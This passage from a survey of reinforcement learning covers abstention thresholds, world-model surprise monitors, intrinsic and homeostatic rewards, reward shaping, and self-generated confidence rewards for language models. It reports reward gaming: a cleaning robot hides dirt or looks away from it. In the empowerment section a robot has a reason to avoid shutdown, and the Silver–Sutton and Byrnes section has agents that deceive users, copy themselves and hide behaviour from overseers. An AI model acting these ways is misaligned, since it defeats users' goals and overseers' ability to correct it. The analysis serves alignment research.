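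Abstaining teaches this agent nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent can't safely find out whether acting would be good, and Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in that case. Like asking, the method works less well when situations have many dimensions, because the agent has to learn about each cell separately.

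### Confidence as a threshold for acting

A language model can hold back by declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence this way. They put 1,000 factual questions, each with four answer choices, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution.

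GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and gradually became more likely to answer as its confidence rose. Its confidence predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. Abstaining reduced wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but also reduced correct answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

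To test whether low confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They compared its average activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and used the difference to push the model toward high or low confidence on new questions. It abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and changes in how the model used its confidence accounted for a quarter.

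As Gemma's confidence increased from one extreme to the other, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on those answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that the model's decision to abstain drew on hidden information about whether it was right. A confidence threshold therefore doesn't stop a model from giving a wrong answer when its confidence is high.

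Developers can't assume that a model will apply the threshold they give it, either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated confidence, it abstained more at higher thresholds but was much too cautious. A line fitted to the results implies that at 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only about 46%. With a stated threshold of 80%, it would need about 99% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain. Gemma rarely abstained when given GPT-4o's instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. The tests involved only trivia questions, so they don't show that a model would demand more confidence before taking an action it can't undo.

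### Surprise as a warning

An agent can detect an unfamiliar situation when its world model's predictions fail. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept a DreamerV3 agent's world model running after training to predict the next 16 steps, then compared the predictions with what happened. A large error could trigger an emergency stop. The error rose when the researchers increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walker, and it spiked when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick.

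Choosing the threshold is hard here too. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the researchers tripled the elbow's gear ratio to imitate a fault, and the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But earlier, while the arm was picking up a ball normally, the error had reached about 1.5. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during ordinary work.

An agent can also respond to surprise by ignoring the sensor that caused it. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure surprise by how far the sensor readings move the world model's estimate of the current state from its prediction. If surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the set of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. An agent with only one sensor can reject the reading and act on its own prediction. In simulated navigation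 tasks where at least one of several sensors always worked, this method coped better with faults such as glare and blocked views than the alternatives did.

Choosing the least surprising set of sensors can be dangerous because a real emergency is surprising too. If only one camera detects a child stepping into the road, that set may leave the camera out. Stopping would then be safer, although a sudden stop on a motorway can also cause a crash.

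A surprise monitor can catch a model that is confidently wrong, which a confidence threshold can't, but only after a prediction has failed. That may be early enough when a wheel begins to slip, but it is too late when the action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

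## How can an internal evaluator put a value on states of the world?

When a robot drives onto a charging dock, it gets a voltage reading, wheel data and a camera image, but no reward. An animal that finds water gets a taste and a wet throat. In both cases, something inside the agent has to turn what it senses into a number that learning can use. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* compares reward to colour, which the brain also constructs from sensory data.

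*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced some built-in preferences. A robot's designer has to specify preferences by hand, as a rule that scores states. The rule can use only what the robot senses, but it should give high scores to states that are actually good.

### The critic inside the animal

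Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divide an animal's environment into external and internal parts. They consider the usual textbook picture of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on an environment and gets rewards back from it, seriously misleading for animals. The external environment is the world outside the body. The internal environment is everything in the animal outside its decision-making process, including its muscles and the built-in critic that computes its rewards. All reward signals come from the internal environment, even the reward for food, which depends on how hungry the animal is. A learned critic only predicts the rewards that the built-in critic produces.

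The psychologist Clark Hull thought that only the relief of bodily needs was rewarding by nature, and that animals learned to like everything else by association. Singh and colleagues review evidence against this. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach them. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that exploring leads to food.

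Singh and colleagues therefore asked which built-in rewards evolution would favour. They defined the best reward function as

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

where h is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward function r, and F is its fitness, a separate measure of success. In their simulation, fitness was the number of meals. The agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always held food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped.

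In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 reward functions the researchers tried rewarded eating, but it also gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening boxes long before they held any food. It ate more meals than an agent whose reward depended only on whether it had just eaten. Agents with some other reward functions kept the boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

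### Rewarding a return to balance

Hull's idea still works well for needs such as water and warmth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a formula. The body has several variables to regulate, such as temperature and glucose, and each has an ideal level called a set point. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

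D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how sharply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose water is the only variable, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from the set point. The table shows the reward for drinking 4 units.

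| Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same drink is worth less as the animal's thirst fades, and becomes a punishment once the animal has had enough. Under the formula, another need also lowers the reward for drinking. If the animal with a deficit of 10 is equally short of food, the reward for the drink falls from 64 to about 35. The formula also makes the animal cautious, because a guaranteed 4 units gives a reward of 64, while an even chance of 8 units or nothing gives 48 on average.

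An agent with this reward can learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

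This design needs to discount future rewards. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that almost dies of thirst and then recovers would earn as much as one that stays comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with a discount factor below 1, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest.

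They also argue that such an agent can learn to avoid deadly states without visiting them. Their simulated agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit per action. Among 100,000 agents, none strayed more than 61 units away in 1,500 trials, because each step in the wrong direction brought a punishment that made the next one less likely. This protection depends on the steps being small, so it would not help against a poison that kills a healthy animal in a single dose.

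Later work has extended the approach to salt appetite and, with neural networks, to long-term eating habits. But a designer who uses it must still decide which variables matter and what their set points should be. These choices are fairly easy for a battery but much harder for "a tidy house" or "a helpful answer".

### Keeping options open

Empowerment avoids the need for set points by valuing a state for the options it gives the agent. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as a measure of the options that are both available and visible to an organism. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula for the next n steps:

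E = max I(S; A)

A is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after them, and I(S; A) is the information the actions carry about the reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot senses its position and can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. On open floor it can reach five different readings, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, or 1.6 bits, and locked in a crate it has only one, or 0 bits. An agent that seeks higher empowerment would therefore leave the corner for the open floor without being told that corners are bad.

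Taking the maximum prevents a large number of useless actions from hiding a useful one. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose at random, its actions would carry about 0.08 bits of information about the result. Its empowerment is a full bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that this best way of choosing is different from how the agent actually behaves, so empowerment measures what the agent could do.

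With empowerment, the designer chooses a sensor instead of a goal, but that choice also affects what the agent will pursue. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer selects which parts of the future state count. For example, a working light switch adds nothing to the value of a room if a robot's sensor measures only its position, but it can add up to one bit if the sensor also measures brightness.

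Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the options are good. The ability to start a fire counts as much as the ability to put one out. An evaluator of this kind gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off, since a robot without power has only one possible future.

Alternatively, the robot can protect a person's options instead of its own. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment for a person who acts alongside a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment, so a robot that blocked a doorway could lower the person's score. The measure is in bits so that it can be compared with the number of goals the person might have. For example, singling out one of eight equally likely goals takes three bits.

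### Fixed costs and learned critics

Homeostatic reward and empowerment are rules for scoring a state. An agent also has to value states that lead to good or bad scores later. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for this that combines a fixed rule with a learned prediction:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

C(s) is the cost of state s, which the agent tries to keep low. IC is the intrinsic cost, a built-in measure of discomfort, which might come from damage, a low battery or having nothing to learn. TC is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent stores past states with their intrinsic costs and trains the critic to predict later costs from earlier states. To act, it uses its world model to search for a sequence of actions with a low total cost.

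LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that learning couldn't make the agent's basic drives drift. However, the intrinsic cost scores the agent's internal description of the world, which comes from a learned perception system. If the perception system starts to classify injured people as furniture, a fixed penalty for injuring people will no longer apply to them.

Byrnes, who proposed the veto rule for conflicted agents, thinks the human brain has a similar division of labour. One part, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, is hard-wired and includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The rest, including the cortex, learns from experience. A decision to eat cake would go roughly like this:

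1. The learning part comes up with the idea of eating cake.
2. Learned predictors estimate what the idea will lead to, in terms that the steering part can use, such as sweetness, pain or nausea.
3. The steering part, which has no concept of cake, combines these estimates by a fixed rule and approves or rejects the idea.
4. If the person eats the cake, the actual sweetness or nausea corrects the predictors.

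In this account, the brain credits a pleasant or unpleasant signal mainly to whatever thought is active when it arrives, which is sometimes the wrong one. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt a flutter in her stomach on a date, took it for love, and turned out to have the flu. The predictors also learn little from secondhand information. Someone who has only read about cocaine may be certain that it would feel intensely good and still feel no pull toward it. This account is a hypothesis about the brain and is partly speculative, but the distinction between what an agent expects to be rewarded for and what it is drawn toward matters for any agent with a learned critic.

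### When the critic meets something new

A learned critic is necessary because built-in rewards are often rare. Suppose a robot gets a built-in reward of 1 only when its battery starts charging. Temporal-difference updates spread that value to earlier states, which earn no built-in reward. With a discount of 0.9, the state just before the dock becomes worth 0.9.

With a table of states, the critic could value only the places it had visited. A neural network also values new places by their resemblance to old ones. If every dock in the robot's experience had a blue light, the critic may learn that a blue light just ahead is worth 0.9. It would then assign the same value to a blue exit sign in a new building.

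The robot drives to the sign and gets no reward. The temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and with a step size of 0.5, the critic's value for the blue light falls to 0.45. If the critic relies on colour alone, its value for real docks falls too, until it learns to tell docks from signs.

So the built-in reward can correct an overvalued state only after the robot has gone there. If the blue sign hangs over a stairwell, the correction comes too late. The reward may never correct an undervalued state, such as a dock with a green light, because the robot has no reason to go there.

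Planning makes overvaluation worse, because an agent that compares many plans tends to choose one that the critic has overrated. Suppose 100 plans are all worth nothing, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring plan will appear to be worth about 2.5. The critic is especially likely to make large errors on unusual plans, because it was trained on nothing like them.

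### Adding hints without changing the goal

If the built-in reward is too rare for the robot ever to find, the critic has no value to spread back to earlier states. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but this can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

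Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, which can be any estimate of how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, every potential except the initial one appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The discounted total of the added rewards is therefore −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. Since every policy gains or loses the same amount, the best policy stays the same. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero.

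For example, a delivery robot is two steps from a door and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the door. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0.5 two steps away, 0.8 one step away and 0 at the door. The table compares going straight to the door with stepping forward and back forever.

| Added reward | Go to the door | Step back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 for each step forward | 1.47 | 1.58 |
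| Potential-based | 0.40 | −0.50 |

The simple bonus makes stepping back and forth the best policy. The potential-based reward lowers both totals by 0.5, so going to the door is still better by 0.9. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form will change the best policy in some environments. Curiosity bonuses generally don't have this form, so they can permanently distract an agent unless they fade.

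A learned critic's estimate V can serve as the potential. The reward plus the added term is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference error. An inaccurate critic may slow learning here, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Adding V(s′) alone to the reward can change the best policy, because the agent then earns reward for reaching states with high estimated value even if it never obtains the reward that V predicts.

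*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely visit the most rewarding states and can often visit others that have high value but give little reward themselves. For example, suppose a robot can make one delivery every 20 steps, worth 1 point, for an average of 0.05 per step. If its designer adds 0.06 for every step on the charging dock, because charged robots make more deliveries, the robot does best by never leaving. With a potential-based reward, each step in place instead earns (γ − 1)Φ, which is negative whenever the potential Φ is positive.

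### Scoring the sensor reading

These rules assume that the evaluator has access to the actual state of the world. In practice it has only sensor readings, and the agent can change those to get a higher score without improving the world.

Animals have this problem too, because digestion is slow. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain computes reward from an estimate of how food or drink will affect the body, based on taste and smell. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though both reduced their thirst.

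Saccharine distorts the same estimate because it tastes nutritious but contains no calories. Under the drive formula from the earlier table, an animal that is 10 units short of energy gets a reward of 64 from a first mouthful of real food worth 4 units and 32 from a second, after which it is nearly full. If saccharine tastes like 4 units but supplies none, every mouthful gives a reward of 64, because the deficit never shrinks. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the estimates are unbiased.

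A cleaning robot can have the same problem. Suppose a room has ten dirty patches, and at the end of each minute the robot loses a point for every dirty patch its camera can see. Another rule gives it a point for every patch it vacuums. The table shows what four behaviours would earn in 20 minutes.

| Behaviour | Score for seeing no dirt | Score for vacuuming dirt | Patches left |
|---|---|---|---|
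| Vacuum one patch a minute | −45 | 10 | 0 |
| Face the wall | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep two patches a minute under the rug | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| Vacuum everything, empty the bag on the floor, start again | −100 | 19 | 1 |

The rule for seeing no dirt favours facing the wall, and the rule for vacuuming dirt favours emptying the bag. Neither favours simply cleaning the room. The robot can learn to face the wall without planning to deceive anyone. If it happens to turn that way during exploration, its score jumps to the maximum, and learning makes that turn more likely.

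A better evaluator would score the robot's estimate of the whole room. If its world model still includes the ten patches when they are out of view, the robot loses 10 points a minute by facing the wall, or 200 in total. But the score is only as accurate as the model. If the model omits dirt under the rug, sweeping dirt there still scores −20, which is better than the score for actually cleaning. This is a particular problem for an agent that turned to trial and error because its model was poor.

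A sensor that the robot can't move, such as a ceiling camera, would stop it from looking away, but not from using the rug. Neither facing the wall nor using the rug changes the evaluator itself. An agent that could reprogram the camera or rewrite the score would have more options, which are studied as reward tampering.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Despite these problems, some researchers want AI systems to rely much more on measurements of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that training on human judgements limits what an agent can achieve. An expert who approves or rejects a proposed experiment is guessing at its results, so the agent can't learn to propose experiments that are better than the expert realises. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant might learn from a user's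 resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials science agent from the measured strength of a new alloy.

People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences they have experienced. For example, someone who eats a cake can report that it was tasty, whereas a chef who judges the cake by its recipe is predicting how it will taste.

Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single measurement wouldn't produce an assistant that does what its user wants. They suggest two levels of learning. A neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit the user's request, so that "improve my fitness" might become a mixture of heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent would then learn by trial and error to raise the combined score, while the user's occasional feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of feedback could direct a large amount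 of independent learning.

Byrnes agrees that such agents could become extremely capable, but argues that the proposal doesn't solve the main problem. A very capable agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and step count would do best by forcing the user to exercise or by falsifying the readings. User feedback doesn't solve this, because an agent can also earn approval by deceiving or pressuring the user. A clever way of choosing between mixtures of measurements doesn't help if every available mixture leads to bad behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough.

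Byrnes also worries that, even with a perfect reward function, the learned critic can misjudge a plan unlike anything in the agent's experience, such as a plan to copy the agent to another computer. The reward would correct the critic only after the agent had carried out the plan.

Silver and Sutton partly anticipate the objection about rewards. They suggest that people could correct a bad reward function step by step. If an agent made too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system, and they concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect AI to improve itself more slowly because real-world experiments take time.

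Byrnes expects this kind of correction to work for quite a while and to make such systems look safe. It would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle to its current goal. The agent might then hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it. One commenter on Byrnes's critique replied that developers may have to solve much of the reward problem anyway, because agents that game their rewards won't become very capable. That is plausible for failures that make a product useless, such as a cleaning robot that stares at the wall. It is less convincing for a robot that hides dirt well enough to satisfy its owner, because sales and reviews wouldn't reveal the fault.

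The question now matters commercially. Kahn (2026), *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* put the company's valuation at $5.1 billion and noted that critics question what would stop its systems from pursuing an unintended proxy for the real goal. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since some people are both highly capable and kind, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

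## How can a model's own confidence serve as its reward?

An answer key or a set of test cases can score a language model's answers reliably, but many tasks have neither. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DE-Venus* that reference answers take a lot of work to write and are scarcest in fields with few experts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* adds that reliable answers will become harder to get as models match or surpass human specialists.

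In 2025, several groups of researchers kept the usual training procedure, in most cases GRPO, but replaced the answer key with a number computed from the model's own output. This number measured either how confident the model was or how often it repeated an answer.

### Are confident answers right more often?

All these methods assume that confident or repeated answers are more often right. This is plausible because a model that can solve a problem will tend to reach the same answer each time, while a model that is guessing can go wrong in many different ways. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that language models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks.

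Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response, where the model gives its final answer, correlated best with accuracy. Confidence in the early tokens had little correlation with accuracy.

It is less clear whether confidence can separate individual right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that their trained model was significantly more confident when it was right. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and concluded that the same kind of confidence score could not reliably tell right from wrong. Both findings can be true, because average confidence can differ clearly between right and wrong answers even when most of the individual scores overlap. On complex reasoning tasks, the correct answer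 is often in the minority, according to Wu, Tan and colleagues in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

### Measuring confidence

At each position t in its answer, a language model assigns a probability pₜ(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. Confidence-based rewards differ in how they turn these probabilities into one number. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the answer and V is the vocabulary size.

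INTUITOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty:

self-certainty = −(1 / TV) Σₜ Σᵥ ln(V · pₜ(v))

This is the average distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. With a two-word vocabulary, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give −½(ln 1.8 + ln 0.2) ≈ 0.51, while 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.02. The score doesn't depend on which word is correct, so it is still 0.51 if the word with probability 0.9 is wrong.

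RENT, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, uses the negative of the token entropy defined earlier, averaged over the answer:

reward = (1 / T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

In the two-word example, this gives −0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.67 for 0.6 and 0.4, so it also scores the more confident distribution higher. But the two measures can rank distributions differently when there are more than two words.

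| Probabilities of three words | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | −0.70 | 1.67 |

Negative entropy is higher when the model puts most of its probability on a single word. Self-certainty gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight. In a three-word vocabulary, it can therefore be high when the model splits its probability about evenly between two words and gives the third almost none. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point.

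A third measure is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Every extra token lowers the product, so this reward favours short answers. An answer of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, scores 0.35, while an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores 0.006. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead removes this penalty on length, and the longer answer then scores higher.

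EM-RL, by Agarwal and colleagues, has one version that uses this average as the reward and another that uses negative token entropy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes two related methods from the same work. One trains the model directly to lower its entropy, without a reward. The other lowers the entropy while the model answers, without changing its parameters.

### Counting votes

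Test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares complete answers instead of token probabilities. It uses the majority-vote reward described earlier, which is 1 for an attempt that gives the most common answer and 0 for any other. SRT, a method by Shafayat and colleagues, uses the same reward.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and five attempts give 12 while three give 15. Each attempt that gives the majority answer, 12, gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0, so the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 for each attempt that gave 12 and 0 − 0.625 = −0.625 for each that gave 15. If the true answer is 15, all eight rewards are wrong.

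More attempts do not necessarily help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a vote that goes wrong by bad luck in sampling and a vote that goes wrong because the model really does favour a wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, they show that the chance of the first kind of error is at most

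exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where m is the number of attempts and ρ is the chance that a single attempt is right. This shrinks quickly as m grows. The second kind of error doesn't shrink at all, and a larger sample makes the wrong result more certain. The table shows the chance that the majority is right.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 9 attempts | 65 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | about 95% |
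| 40% | 40% | 27% | about 5% |

Wang and colleagues designed a training method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. But it can't tell when a large majority has chosen a wrong answer, and they argue that in general no method can without outside information.

Voting also requires short final answers that a program can compare. EMPO, another method from 2025, loosens this requirement by grouping answers with similar meanings. Each answer's reward is its group's share of all the answers, so in the example above, 12 would earn 0.625 and 15 would earn 0.375.

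### INTUITOR and RENT

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems without using the answers. For comparison, they trained the same model with the answer key and with a majority vote. The table shows the percentage correct on two maths tests and two programming tests.

| | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
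| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| INTUITOR | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

INTUITOR performed nearly as well as training with an answer key on maths and better on code, although its model had trained only on maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers the whole answer, not just the final result. Their model wrote longer and more detailed reasoning than the others.

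After ten updates, or about 1,280 problems, the INTUITOR model had already improved to 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores. That is fast for learning new mathematics, and some of the improvement may have come from following instructions better. The clearest example is the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before training. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%.

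Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this by rewarding models only for putting the answer in the right format. They also tried a reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition. The average also includes GSM8K and GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
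|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 50.2 |
| Correct format | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Random | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty (INTUITOR) | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 57.7 |

All three rewards based on confidence beat the format and random rewards, so confidence contributed to the gains. But random rewards produced about a third of RENT's average gain. RENT's lead over the majority vote also depends entirely on AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four tests, the majority vote was very slightly ahead.

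On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, the format reward did slightly better than RENT for three of the six models. Those three already scored between 75% and 91%, so they had less room to improve. Mistral 7B, which started at 38.1%, reached 49.2% with RENT and 39.3% with the format reward.

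### TTRL

Zuo and colleagues also trained on the test questions themselves. They had the model attempt each question 64 times, used those attempts to find the most common answer, and trained on 32 of them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained less on MATH-500, rising from 48.6% to 63.7%.

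TTRL trains a model's single attempts toward its own majority vote, but they can become more accurate than the initial vote. On AMC problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original 16-attempt vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the new votes TTRL takes throughout training. As the model improves, its votes become better training targets. On MATH-500, training with the majority vote did nearly as well as training with the real answers to the same questions.

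The starting scores probably understate what the models could already do. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on the hardest before training. If lack of skill had been the main obstacle, the gap should have been much larger. After training, the scores were 71.2% and 39.2%, and the average answer to an easy problem had shrunk from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model had probably been losing points because its answers were too long. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 83.6% scored by Alibaba's instruction-trained version.

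*TTRV* later extended these rewards to models that also take images as input, rewarding frequent answers and low entropy. Yang and colleagues built TTRL, INTUITOR and EM-RL into one training system, which can use real answers where they exist and the model's own signals elsewhere. Some of its configurations, using 10% of the labels, beat fully labelled training on standard benchmarks.

### Lucky hits

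TTRL improved results on AIME even though the majority vote was initially right on just 37% of the problems. Still, 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

For example, suppose the true answer is 7 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 3, 5, 7, 9, 20 and 31. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the attempts that gave 3, 5, 9, 20 and 31 still earn 0, as they should, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Scattered mistakes therefore produce fewer wrong rewards than mistakes that agree, like the five 12s and three 15s in the earlier case. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of attempts on average.

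The 92% figure doesn't by itself show that the rewards teach the model anything useful. If a model is right on 13% of its attempts, a program that gave every attempt a 0 would be correct 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing because every advantage would be zero. In the example, the two attempts that gave 12 have an advantage of +0.75 and the one correct attempt has −0.25, so training still moves the model toward the wrong answer to that question. Any benefit must come from questions where the vote is right, or from general habits such as finishing an answer properly.

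### Curiosity in reverse

Rewarding a model for becoming confident is the opposite of using an exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for going where it is unsure. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, while RENT minimises it.

Rewarding uncertainty and rewarding confidence can both make sense because the agents are in different situations. A robot that enters an unfamiliar room sees what is inside, so its uncertainty leads it to new data. A model that answers a maths question without an answer key or a tool gets no new information, so the most it can do is use what it already knows more consistently. If it earned a reward for being unsure, it would learn to give more varied answers.

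The two kinds of reward also respond differently to errors. A curious robot that overestimates its uncertainty usually corrects the mistake by collecting data. But when a model rewarded for its confidence is confident of a wrong answer, the high reward makes it more confident, which raises the reward the next time, and so sharpening can end in collapse.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

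The methods so far still need people to supply the questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that requirement by training two models together, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them:

1. The Challenger writes a set of problems.
2. The Solver attempts each problem several times, and the program measures how often its answers agree.
3. The Challenger earns the most for problems on which the Solver's confidence is close to 50%, and loses reward for repeating itself.
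4. The Solver trains on the problems with a majority-vote reward.

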